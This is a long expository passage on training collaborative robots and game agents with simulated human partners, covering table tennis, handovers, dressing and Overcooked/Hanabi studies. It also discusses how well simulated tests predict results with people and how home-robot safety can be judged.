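In the Overcooked, Habitat 3.0 and *PARTNR* studies, people interacted with the agents only on a screen. Researchers have also used simulated people to train robots to play table tennis, take objects from someone's hand and dress people, and then tested the robots with people in the same room. These simulated people were much cruder than those in *PARTNR*. The table tennis player only sent balls over the net, the person handing over objects was a hand repeating a recorded movement, and the person being dressed never moved. The robots could still do much of each task with real people, partly because the people cooperated or held still.

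### Table tennis: refitting the model of the player

In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm at Google to play cooperative table tennis with a person, where both try to keep the ball in play for as long as possible. The policy received the ball's position and the robot's joint angles, and set the speeds of the robot's eight joints 75 times a second.

To simulate a player realistically, the researchers needed recordings of people playing with the robot. But nobody can play with a robot that can't yet return a ball. Behaviour cloning doesn't solve this problem, because recordings of people hitting balls at an idle robot don't show how they play once it hits back. The researchers therefore started with a rough model and improved it in a loop:

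1. A person hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. The researchers fit a first model, M₀, to these shots.
2. The policy trains in simulation to return balls drawn from M₀.
3. The policy moves to the real robot and continues to learn while playing with the same person.
4. The researchers add the person's new shots to the data and fit a better model, M₁. The policy returns to simulation, keeping what it learned on the real robot, and trains with M₁.

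After another round with the person, the researchers fitted M₂ and repeated the process, completing three rounds in simulation and three on the real robot. Each round with the person took about two hours.

The model of the player consists of 16 numbers. They are the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position and velocity, each in three dimensions, and of its landing point on the robot's side, in two dimensions. For each simulated shot, the program draws a ball at random from within these limits. The ball then flies with acceleration

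a = g − k‖v‖v,

where g is gravity, v is the ball's velocity, and k is about 0.14 per metre for a table tennis ball. At 6 metres per second, air resistance slows the ball by about 5 metres per second every second, roughly half the strength of gravity.

This simulated player has no body, and it never has to hit a ball the robot has returned because each training episode ends after one shot and one return. Abeyruwan and colleagues reasoned that a robot able to return any single ball can also keep up a rally, as long as the practice balls cover those that come up in real play. But in a real rally, each shot depends on the one before. A person who stretches for a wide ball may hit it back weakly, whereas the simulated player's next shot doesn't depend on where the robot put the last one. The model also leaves out spin, tiredness, skill and intention.

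The first refit changed the model considerably. For one player, the ball's highest sideways speed rose from 1.50 metres per second in M₀ to 3.40 in M₁ and 3.45 in M₂. The range of its sideways starting positions grew from 0.77 metres to 1.58 and then 1.66. For the first recordings, players had lobbed balls from one side of the table. Once the robot was returning balls, players presumably had to hit them from wherever they landed.

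Five people each trained their own policy. Rallies averaged 22 hits, and the longest reached 150. These figures count hits by both players, so the robot returned the ball about 11 times in an average rally. The average is slightly inflated because the researchers reported only the 50 longest of up to 60 rallies from each test.

For comparison, each person also trained a policy that had learned in simulation from M₀ alone, with as much practice as they gave the refitted policy. With refitting, rallies were about 70% longer for the two beginners and about 175% longer for the two intermediate players, but much shorter for the one advanced player. Across all five players, refitting lengthened rallies by about 9%, which was not statistically significant. The difference was significant without the advanced player, but the researchers decided to leave that player out after seeing the results. They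 had also based the skill levels on rally lengths in the study itself.

Abeyruwan and colleagues suggest that spin caused the advanced player's result. The robot had learned to hit fast returns with topspin, which makes a ball dip and then shoot forward when it bounces. The player answered with even faster topspin, and the robot hit many of these balls past the end of the table. Because the simulated balls had no spin, the policy could learn to handle spin only during its few hours with the real player. This player's policy had performed better after the first round on the real robot, before any refitting, than it did at the end. The researchers had time to complete the procedure only once per player, so chance may also have contributed.

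The refitted policies did better with people whose shots had not been used to train them. Each policy played two other members of the group. The refitted policies' average rally length was about 70% of what it had been with their own trainers, compared with about 30% for the policies trained with M₀ alone. Even the advanced player's refitted policy beat its comparison policy with other players. The comparison policies had apparently become specialised in one person's shots, while refitting had widened the range of balls on which the robot trained.

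Only five people played, and four of them had co-written the paper. The players did not know which version they were playing with, but they all had long experience with the robot. The tests with other players therefore show how the policies cope with unfamiliar shots, not how well a newcomer would play with them.

### Handovers: a hand that follows a recording

In table tennis, a net separates the person from the robot, but in a handover the robot has to grip an object without touching the fingers that hold it. Christen, Hilliges and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, trained an arm to do this in a simulator with 1,000 recorded handover movements. In each one, a simulated hand repeats a real person's movements to pick up an object and hold it out.

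A replayed hand's movements look natural because a person made them, but the hand can't react to the robot. It follows the recorded path at the recorded times, whether the robot has stopped, come from the left or moved straight at the thumb. A real person might turn a mug so that its handle faces the gripper, or pull back to avoid being pinched.

This limitation helps in training because a replayed hand never learns to compensate for the robot's mistakes, so the robot has to do all the adapting. A partner that learns alongside the robot may come to depend on the robot's habits, as Puig and colleagues' virtual partners did in the tidying task.

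Training had two stages. In the first, the robot moved only after the hand had stopped, and a planning program demonstrated how to reach the object. In the second, the hand and the robot moved at the same time. The planner couldn't provide demonstrations for a moving hand, so a frozen copy of the first-stage policy guided the new policy to keep it from getting worse. The robot earned 1 point for a complete handover and none if it touched the hand, dropped the object or ran out of time.

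The robot succeeded in 68.8% of simulated handovers in which it and the simulated person moved at the same time, using recorded human movements that were not in its training data. Without the second stage of training, it succeeded in 62.3%. An earlier policy that had learned to pick up objects from a table succeeded in 36.8%, or 54.9% after further training with simulated handovers. The earlier policy often reached straight for an object that was still moving, while the new one followed the hand and waited for it to stop.

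For the physical robot, Christen and colleagues added computer-generated hand movements to the recordings to cover more ways of holding objects. They then asked two people to hand over ten objects, using three prescribed grips for each hand. The earlier policy in this comparison was trained only on tabletop objects.

| How the person held the object | Trained with replayed hands | Earlier policy |
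|---|---|---|
| In a common grip | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Horizontally | 15 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| From above, with the hand covering much of it | 31 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| All grips | 82 of 120 | 54 of 120 |

Training with hands helped most when the person's hand was in the way, because the robot had to find another place to grip. Horizontal objects remained difficult, since the robot had to rotate its gripper to take them.

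Six other people then handed over the same objects however they liked. The new policy succeeded 88.9% of the time and the earlier one 80.0%. Christen and colleagues observed that people often adjusted the object at the last moment so that the robot could grasp it, which a replayed hand can't do. This may explain why the new policy did better here than in the prescribed test, where it succeeded in 68% of handovers. But people may also have chosen easier grips. In the prescribed test, the new policy succeeded in 90% of handovers with the common grip and the earlier policy in 78%, close to their results with the six people.

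The six people agreed more strongly that the new policy adapted to how they held the object (an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the earlier policy). But they agreed less with "I felt safe while the robot was moving" (3.2, compared with 4.0) and more that the robot might pinch them (2.7, compared with 2.0). Several people said the gripper pushed too hard or came too close to their fingers.

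The reward probably contributed to the lower safety ratings. During training, the robot lost the point for the handover if it touched the hand, but it received no penalty for passing a few millimetres from a finger. The replayed hand also didn't flinch, so coming close never made the task harder. Christen and colleagues propose using force sensors and taking the distance to the hand into account in training. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that most participants preferred the new policy overall. The safety ratings came from six people, so they are only a warning sign, but a success rate would not have revealed the problem.

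People also changed their behaviour as they learned how the robot worked, so Christen and colleagues suggest training the robot together with a simulated person who learns too. Such a partner could react to the robot, but joint training would bring back the risk that the two develop habits real people don't share.

### Dressing: a body that stays still

Dressing involves much longer contact than a handover, and cloth is harder to simulate than a mug. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *One Policy to Dress Them All*, trained a robot arm to pull one sleeve from a person's hand up to the shoulder. The robot was already holding the garment, and the person was supposed to keep their own arm still.

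The simulated people differed in height, body shape and arm position, but none of them moved. The researchers divided the possible arm positions into 27 ranges, according to how far the shoulder and elbow were bent. They created 50 bodies for each range and paired each body with a hospital gown and four cardigans, which gave 6,750 combinations. They set aside a tenth of the bodies for testing.

The reward grew as the sleeve moved up the arm. On the upper arm, it was

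r = F + 5d,

where F is the length of the forearm and d is how far the sleeve has passed the elbow. The factor of 5 encouraged the robot to make the turn at the elbow instead of stopping there. The researchers also subtracted points for pulling too hard or bringing the gripper too close to the skin.

In simulation, a single policy trained on all arm positions at once covered only 34% of the upper arm on average. The researchers therefore trained 27 separate policies, one for each range of positions, and used them to teach a single policy that covered 68%. Jha and colleagues had a similar problem in Overcooked when they combined varied kitchens with a partly random partner.

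In the human study, 17 people aged 19 to 29 held their arms in five positions and tried on five garments. Over 425 attempts, the robot covered an average of 86% of the arm and 71% of the upper arm. An attempt counted as a success if the sleeve passed a mark four fifths of the way up the upper arm, and 57% of attempts succeeded. In 85 matched attempts, this policy succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 1% for the policy trained on all positions at once.

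Participants had to hold still for one to two minutes at a time, and most had sore arms after 30 attempts. Many people who need help with dressing would find this harder than healthy adults in their twenties do. They might also have tremors or be unable to bend their arms into the required position.

The robot would have had trouble with a moving person even if the simulated bodies had moved. It recorded the shape of the arm with a depth camera before dressing began, because the sleeve would soon hide the arm. During dressing, it tracked the garment and its gripper but relied on that earlier image of the arm. When a person lowered an elbow, the robot kept guiding the sleeve towards the elbow's original position.

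Wang and colleagues tested how much movement the robot could tolerate. In simulation, it kept 75% of its original performance when the shoulder or elbow angle changed by an average of 8.6 degrees after the image was taken. On the physical robot, one participant tried four changes. The robot coped with three changes of 5 degrees but failed when the participant bent the elbow inwards by 10 degrees. It also succeeded in four tests in which a participant kept moving the forearm or shoulder by up to 10 centimetres either way. This difference may arise because an arm that moves back and forth keeps returning to roughly its expected position, while a bent elbow stays out of place, but with so few attempts it could also be chance.

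Later work has dealt with force and movement mainly with real data. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept a vision-based policy trained in simulation but trained a force predictor on real dressing attempts, because simulators don't calculate the forces between cloth and skin accurately enough. Their robot chooses movements that advance the sleeve while keeping the predicted force within a limit. In 240 attempts with 10 people, it performed much better than earlier methods.

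*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) tests the robot with seven large arm movements, meant to represent unpredictable behaviour such as tremors, muscle spasms or changes of posture. Before these tests, the researchers trained the policy further with data from people, but that data did not include four of the seven movements or either of the test garments.

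*Dressing in Motion* (2026) trained separate policies for simulation and for the physical robot, each on its own data. The physical robot tilts its gripper back when a person raises a shoulder and changes its angle when someone is holding a phone. It outperformed the comparison methods in dressing progress, tolerance of movement and comfort. This result shows that robots can learn to dress people who move, but it isn't evidence that simulated people can teach them to, because the physical robot's policy used nothing learned in simulation.

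A person can also make dressing easier by moving. In *Wearing A Coat* (2026), a two-armed robot helped someone into a coat while the person reached towards the sleeves. After about 15 seconds, the first sleeve was on and the person changed position for the second. The robot tracked the new arm position and finished putting the coat on. The demonstration shows that the robot can follow a cooperative person, but it does not show how much time or effort the cooperation saved.

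### Carrying objects together

When two people carry a table, each can feel what the other is doing through the table. A simulated carrier therefore has to push and pull realistically as well as walk in the right direction. The humanoid robots in *Cognition to Control* trained with simulated carriers.

*Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) presents a humanoid robot trained by reinforcement learning to carry objects with a partner. The policy uses only measurements of the robot's own body, such as its joint positions, so the robot can respond to the person only through how the load moves it. In simulation, the method reduced the human partner's effort by 31% compared with other methods. This does not show how much effort a real person would save, since a person might pull harder to correct the robot or let it take more of the weight. The researchers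 also tested the robot with 23 people and report that it followed their movements smoothly in a variety of situations.

### Errors in the physics and errors in the simulated person

A robot trained in simulation can fail with real people because the simulator models either the physical world or the person inaccurately. Christen and colleagues isolated the first cause by running the same recorded hand movements in a different physics simulator. When the robot and hand moved together, success fell from 68.8% to 39.6%. Dropped objects rose from 17.8% to 43.8% of attempts, while collisions with the hand stayed at about 9%. Because the hand movements were the same, the additional failures came from the change in physics.

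Part of the loss came from the network that decides when to close in on the object. Replacing that network with a fixed delay raised success in the second simulator to 47.9%. The test compares two simulators rather than a simulator with reality, but it shows how much small differences in contact and friction can matter even when the simulated person stays the same.

In table tennis, Abeyruwan and colleagues could change the player model without changing the physics. They trained another policy in simulation, using a refitted player model from the start. With beginners and intermediate players, it did about as well as the policy trained through the whole loop, although it had only 35% as much practice with a real person. The loop therefore helped mainly by improving the player model. Developers still need a way to obtain that model, such as the loop.

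The model did not have to be exact. In a test with one person and no practice on the real robot, a moderate range of shots chosen by hand worked about as well as the refitted model. A very wide one, which included balls flying at up to 35 metres per second, made rallies about 40% shorter. Training on shots that no partner would play apparently made the robot worse at returning real ones.

Errors in the simulated equipment remained even when the models of the player improved. After each additional round of training in simulation, a policy's rallies with the person were shorter than before that round, and it needed more practice on the real robot to recover. The policy failed completely on the physical robot unless the simulator included delays in the cameras and motors. Spin involves errors in both the simulated equipment and the model of the player, because the simulator has to calculate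 how spin affects the ball and the model has to include people who use it.

The robot succeeded in all 50 attempts to dress a manikin, which has a human shape but can't move, using the same five real garments as in the human study. The simulated physics was therefore accurate enough to dress a still arm in the manikin's position. The robot did less well with people whose arms were in a similar position. Wang and colleagues suggest that some people's arms were outside the range of simulated sizes and shapes, or that people moved without noticing, either of which would be an error in the simulated person.

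Other dressing failures came from the cloth. Simulated garments stretched more than real ones, so in simulation the robot could pull from high above the arm and still get the sleeve on. On a real arm, the fabric often caught. Movement made this worse, because a less stretchy sleeve leaves less room for an arm in the wrong place. The manikin's arm was tested in only one position, which was fairly straight, while dressing people was hardest when their shoulders and elbows were sharply bent. Testing the manikin in those positions would show how many of the failures happen even when nobody moves.

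## How well tests with simulated partners predict results with people

A developer can test a robot with simulated partners thousands of times before testing it with people. In most of the experiments described so far, the agent that did better with simulated partners also did better with people. But the size of its lead often changed a lot, and in some cases the two agents did equally well with people or the other agent did better.

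### Gaps in simulation and gaps with people

The table compares two kinds of agent in each of nine experiments. The last two columns give the first-named agent's result first.

| Experiment | Agents compared, by how they trained | Partner in the simulated test | People in the study | Measure | In simulation | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues | With a human clone; in self-play | Human proxy | 60 | Score | First agent ahead | First agent ahead by less |
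| Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues | With partners of three skill levels; with finished partners only | Human clone | 114 | Soups delivered | 10.6 and 4.7 | First agent ahead (t = 14.4) |
| Overcooked, Jha and colleagues | In many kitchens; with a partly random partner (E3T) | Agents from other training runs | 80 | Score | First agent ahead | Second agent ahead |
| Overcooked, Kang and colleagues | With partners that avoid certain situations; by six other methods | Human proxies | 40 | Score | First agent ahead in all five kitchens | First agent ahead in all five kitchens |
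| Hanabi, Hu and colleagues | With relabelled copies; in ordinary self-play | Agents from other training runs | 20 | Points out of 25 | 22.5 and about 21 | 15.8 and 9.2 |
| Habitat 3.0 | With one learned partner; with three scripted partners | Ten mixed virtual partners | 30 | Success | 51% and 72% | 100% and 100% |
| *PARTNR*, validation tasks | Fine-tuned language model; prompted language model | Language model | 129 | Steps needed | First agent 2% fewer | First agent 19% fewer |
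| Handovers, Christen and colleagues | With replayed hands; with tabletop objects only | Replayed hands | 6 | Success | 69% and 37% | 89% and 80% |
| Dressing | Taught by 27 specialised policies; trained on all arm positions at once | Motionless bodies | 17 | Upper arm covered (simulation), successful attempts (people) | 68% and 34% | 66% and 1% |

In seven of the nine experiments, the same agent was ahead with both simulated partners and people. However, most of these experiments compared a new method with a weaker one. Researchers also rarely test agents with people if they did badly in simulation, so nobody knows how many of those agents would have done well with people.

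The size of a lead in simulation was a poor predictor of its size with people. In handovers, a lead of 32 percentage points in simulation shrank to 9 with people, probably in part because they adjusted the object at the last moment. In Hanabi, a lead of about 1.5 points in cross-play grew to 6.6 with people, according to *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021).

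### Ranking five methods at once

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, tested whether simulated partners can be used to rank more than two agents correctly. They ranked five training methods with each of three kinds of simulated partner and compared each ranking with the one from a study of 145 people.

One kind of partner was the human proxy and another was a set of self-play agents. The third was their own invention. They trained simulated cooks that want to make soup but also have preferences, such as a dislike of fetching plates. A cook with preferences w receives the reward

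r_w = r + Σ_j w_j φ_j,

where r is the ordinary game reward, φ_j is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the cook's liking for that event. For picking up a plate, w_j could be −20, 0 or 10. No cook had more than three preferences. The researchers also trained a best response to each cook, an agent that learns to earn as much of the ordinary reward as possible with that cook.

The researchers generated up to 194 simulated cooks and kept up to 30 that differed most in how a partner should best respond to them. Testing with two cooks adds little if both need the same kind of help, even if they behave differently. The researchers also included half-trained versions of the chosen cooks to vary their skill.

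An agent A's result with cook B is the fraction of the best response's score that it achieves:

J(A, B) / J(BR(B), B).

Suppose an agent earns 60 points with a slow cook and 60 with a fast one, and the best responses to those cooks earn 80 and 200 (invented figures). Dividing the agent's points by the best response's gives 0.75 with the slow cook and 0.30 with the fast one. Averaging raw scores would count the two games as equally good.

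Each participant in the human study played about a minute with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens. The published comparison covers five of the methods. One, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trains with partners that have hidden preferences. Another, COLE, keeps adding agents to its population to overcome incompatibilities between partners.

| Method | Coordination Ring: people | Ring: cooks with preferences | Ring: human proxy | Ring: self-play agents | Counter Circuit: people | Circuit: cooks with preferences | Circuit: human proxy | Circuit: self-play agents |
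|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preferences | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy method | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with people (r_s) | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | – | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The bottom row gives Spearman's rank correlation with the ranking from people. With five methods, it equals 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Random rankings would give a value of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time and at least 0.60 about 18% of the time.

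Every test ranked self-play last, but ranking the four better methods was harder. With self-play excluded from the ranking, agreement with the results from people in Counter Circuit falls to 0.2 for tests with the human proxy and −0.8 for tests with the self-play agents, so the self-play agents would have misled a developer choosing among the four methods for that layout, and the proxy would have helped little. The proxy predicted results better in Coordination Ring, where the clones of Carroll and colleagues had also played more like people than in Counter Circuit.

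The cooks with preferences did best overall, but two kitchens are a small sample. The hidden-preferences method also trains with partners made much like these test cooks, which could give it an unfair advantage. In Coordination Ring, it did rank one place higher with the test cooks than with people. Rankings also don't show how many soups separate two methods.

### What people's adaptation does to the measurements

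Most simulated partners in these tests don't adapt to the robot, so they exaggerate faults that a person can easily work around, such as the fixed habits of one Habitat 3.0 robot. Simulated partners can also hide faults, as they did with the slow responses of one *PARTNR* robot.

Success rates and team scores don't show how much people adapt to a robot, because they measure what the pair achieved, not who did the work. People with the slower *PARTNR* robot succeeded about as often as people working alone, but they took longer and still did most of the work. Researchers can detect this from completion times if they also time people working without a robot. Many Overcooked studies compare agents only with each other, so they can't show whether a person would have done better alone.

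An agent's speed can also inflate the score in Overcooked. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) therefore changes the game so that both players move at the same time, which makes the score depend more on strategy.

The robot's share of the work shows whether the person is doing most of it, but a low share isn't always a fault. In Habitat 3.0, the robot that moved fewer objects saved people at least as much time as the other robot.

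Collision counts have a similar weakness, since a person can keep them low by staying out of the way, as people did in the 2019 Overcooked study. Comparing where people walk with and without the agent would show whether they are avoiding it.

Researchers pay little attention to waiting, although robots commonly hinder people by making them wait, such as by blocking the sink while someone stands holding a plate. *PARTNR* comes close to measuring this by reporting how long the pair took to pick up the first object. Siu and colleagues mention a set of measures for human-robot teams that includes timing and how much the partners work at the same time, but few of the studies in the table report similar measures.

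People also learn over a session. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second, regardless of which agent came first. Most researchers balance the order so that this learning doesn't favour one agent, but an agent whose odd habits people can learn still benefits more. Reporting the first game separately would show how much difficulty a new user has.

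Participants' ratings can reflect effort that the score doesn't measure, but they also need careful interpretation. Some participants in the Hanabi experiment reported a low mental workload with the learned agent because they had become frustrated and given up on working with it.

### Whether people prefer the agents that score best

Siu and colleagues designed that experiment to compare scores with preferences. They expected a learned agent to score higher with people than a rule-based one, and people to prefer it as a partner. They trained the learned agent with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method of training an agent with relabelled copies of itself. The rule-based agent, SmartBot, used hand-written rules based on conventions common among human players.

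The 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the researchers balanced the order. Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .71). But when participants compared the agents directly, they favoured SmartBot on all seven positive questions, including which one they preferred, trusted more and understood better.

Some people disliked Other-Play even though they scored far higher with it. One earned 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while beginners rated the two about equally.

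Hanabi players depend on hints about their own cards, so a partner's moves have to make sense to them. Some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, a code that no human would guess. One participant complained about the agent's response to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

With only 29 people and widely varying scores, the experiment could have missed a real difference in score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated each agent's teamwork. The agents came from a set of eight, including one that made random moves.

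Without the random agent, the correlation between a pair's score and the teamwork rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The correlation between the ratings and scores from cross-play with unrelated agents was 0.05, which was not significant. The two agents that scored best in cross-play, Other-Play and one trained by a method similar to fictitious co-play, both received low ratings.

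Participants could also press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had information showing that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card known to be playable lowers its teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. That figure is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time. The correlations with such traits are also based on only seven agents.

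The larger study weakens the idea that people dislike learned agents in general. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method meant to keep an agent from relying on private conventions. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings, whereas participants in the 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot. Most participants in the earlier study were experienced players, the group that had disliked Other-Play, which may explain the difference.

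In Overcooked, preferences follow scores more closely. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues ranked the agents in roughly the order of their scores, and Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred the agent with which they made the most deliveries. Both players see the whole kitchen in that game, so an agent's intentions may be easier to guess, and an agent that blocks the way lowers the score as well as frustrating its partner. But in the study by Jha and colleagues, people rated the researchers' own agent above one that scored higher. In the handover study, the more successful robot made people feel less safe.

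Such results are hard to compare because researchers often write their own questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard scales for how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

### Testing specific situations

Average scores and average ratings both miss failures that are rare but serious. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests, each of which checks that one part of a program does the right thing with a particular input. The researchers placed Overcooked agents in situations where the right response is obvious to a person and recorded how often the agents managed it. Their tests cover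 three kinds of problem:

- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is sitting on a counter, for example, or the agent is holding the wrong object. The right response doesn't depend on the partner.
- **Awkward partners.** The partner may insist on delivering a soup while the agent is in the way, and the agent has to move.
- **Partners whose behaviour takes time to recognise.** The partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice and take over the work.

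The researchers varied the positions of the players and objects, because a shift of one square may make a learned agent fail a test it had passed. They ran 50 trials per test in four new kitchens. No trained agent passed more than 65% overall. A planning program with hand-written rules scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on awkward partners and 75% on the third group, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

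The tests and the average reward sometimes led to different conclusions. Agents that began training games from states recorded in human play passed more tests, but their average reward with 20 simulated people stayed the same or fell. Agents trained with a mix of clones and planners earned more reward than those trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think the reward rose mainly because the simulated people used to measure it were the same kind of mix.

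The researchers first tried testing with real people, but the players differed so much that a clear result would have required a very large sample. Scripted situations avoid this problem, but the researchers did not check whether agents that pass more tests also work better with people. Even a perfect result would cover only situations that somebody had thought of.

The tests also leave out conventions almost entirely. Knott and colleagues discarded situations with several reasonable responses because they could not say which response should count as a pass. An agent that always walks anticlockwise could pass every test and still get in the way of someone who prefers to walk clockwise.

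### Who took part, and what they did

Many participants were recruited online and paid, and few seem to have been children, older people or people with disabilities. Carroll and colleagues tested people aged 20 to 59, Wang and colleagues 18 to 35, and the dressing study 19 to 29. The larger Hanabi study didn't record ages and excluded people who got too many questions about the game wrong.

Several studies paid participants based on their results. In the larger Hanabi study, they earned a dollar for each point of their average score. This pay gives people a reason to work around a partner's faults, whereas someone at home may switch the robot off.

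Most Overcooked games lasted about a minute, and many studies used only two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The choice of kitchen affects how much the methods appear to differ. Wang and colleagues found that the methods differed little in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and that larger partner populations clearly helped only in kitchens with several recipes. They also found that all the methods did worse with highly skilled simulated partners than with moderately skilled ones. A resident who has cooked in the same kitchen for thirty years may therefore get less from such an agent than a participant who has just learned the controls.

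Comparisons between studies are unreliable because the baselines differ. In Counter Circuit, people in the study by Wang and colleagues scored higher with fictitious co-play than with the entropy method. Liang and colleagues found the reverse by a wide margin in the same layout, but their fictitious co-play population had only eight seeds. Human baselines can also be weak. The agent in the study by Sarkar and colleagues outscored a human expert, but the expert played with only eight people, who had already practised with all the agents.

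### Judging safe conduct in a home

For safety, the number of episodes matters more than the average result. If a robot completes n independent episodes without a certain accident, the accident's true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 30 people in the Habitat 3.0 study completed 300 episodes with each robot, so even a record with no accidents would be compatible with a rate of one in a hundred, or more than three a year for a household that uses the robot every evening. An accident that happens once in a thousand episodes would have a 74% chance of never appearing in such a study, but would happen about once a day across a thousand homes that use the robot every evening.

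Participants in the studies stepped aside, moved objects into easier positions and held still when asked. Toddlers and people with walking frames are among those who most need a safe robot, but they may do none of these things. The measured collision rates depend partly on participants' efforts to avoid the robot, so the rates don't apply to people who can't make those efforts. Participants in the on-screen studies also didn't risk being hurt by a collision, so even able-bodied people might behave differently in a real corridor.

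Developers could use simulated partners to look for failures as well as to compare averages. A simulated resident can fall in front of the robot or stop suddenly with a pan of boiling water thousands of times without danger to anyone. A robot that fails such a test has a fault worth fixing before it works with people. Passing is weaker evidence, because the simulator may model the person's movement or the physics of contact inaccurately. Developers would still need trials with physical robots that start at low speed and force and include the people who will live with them.
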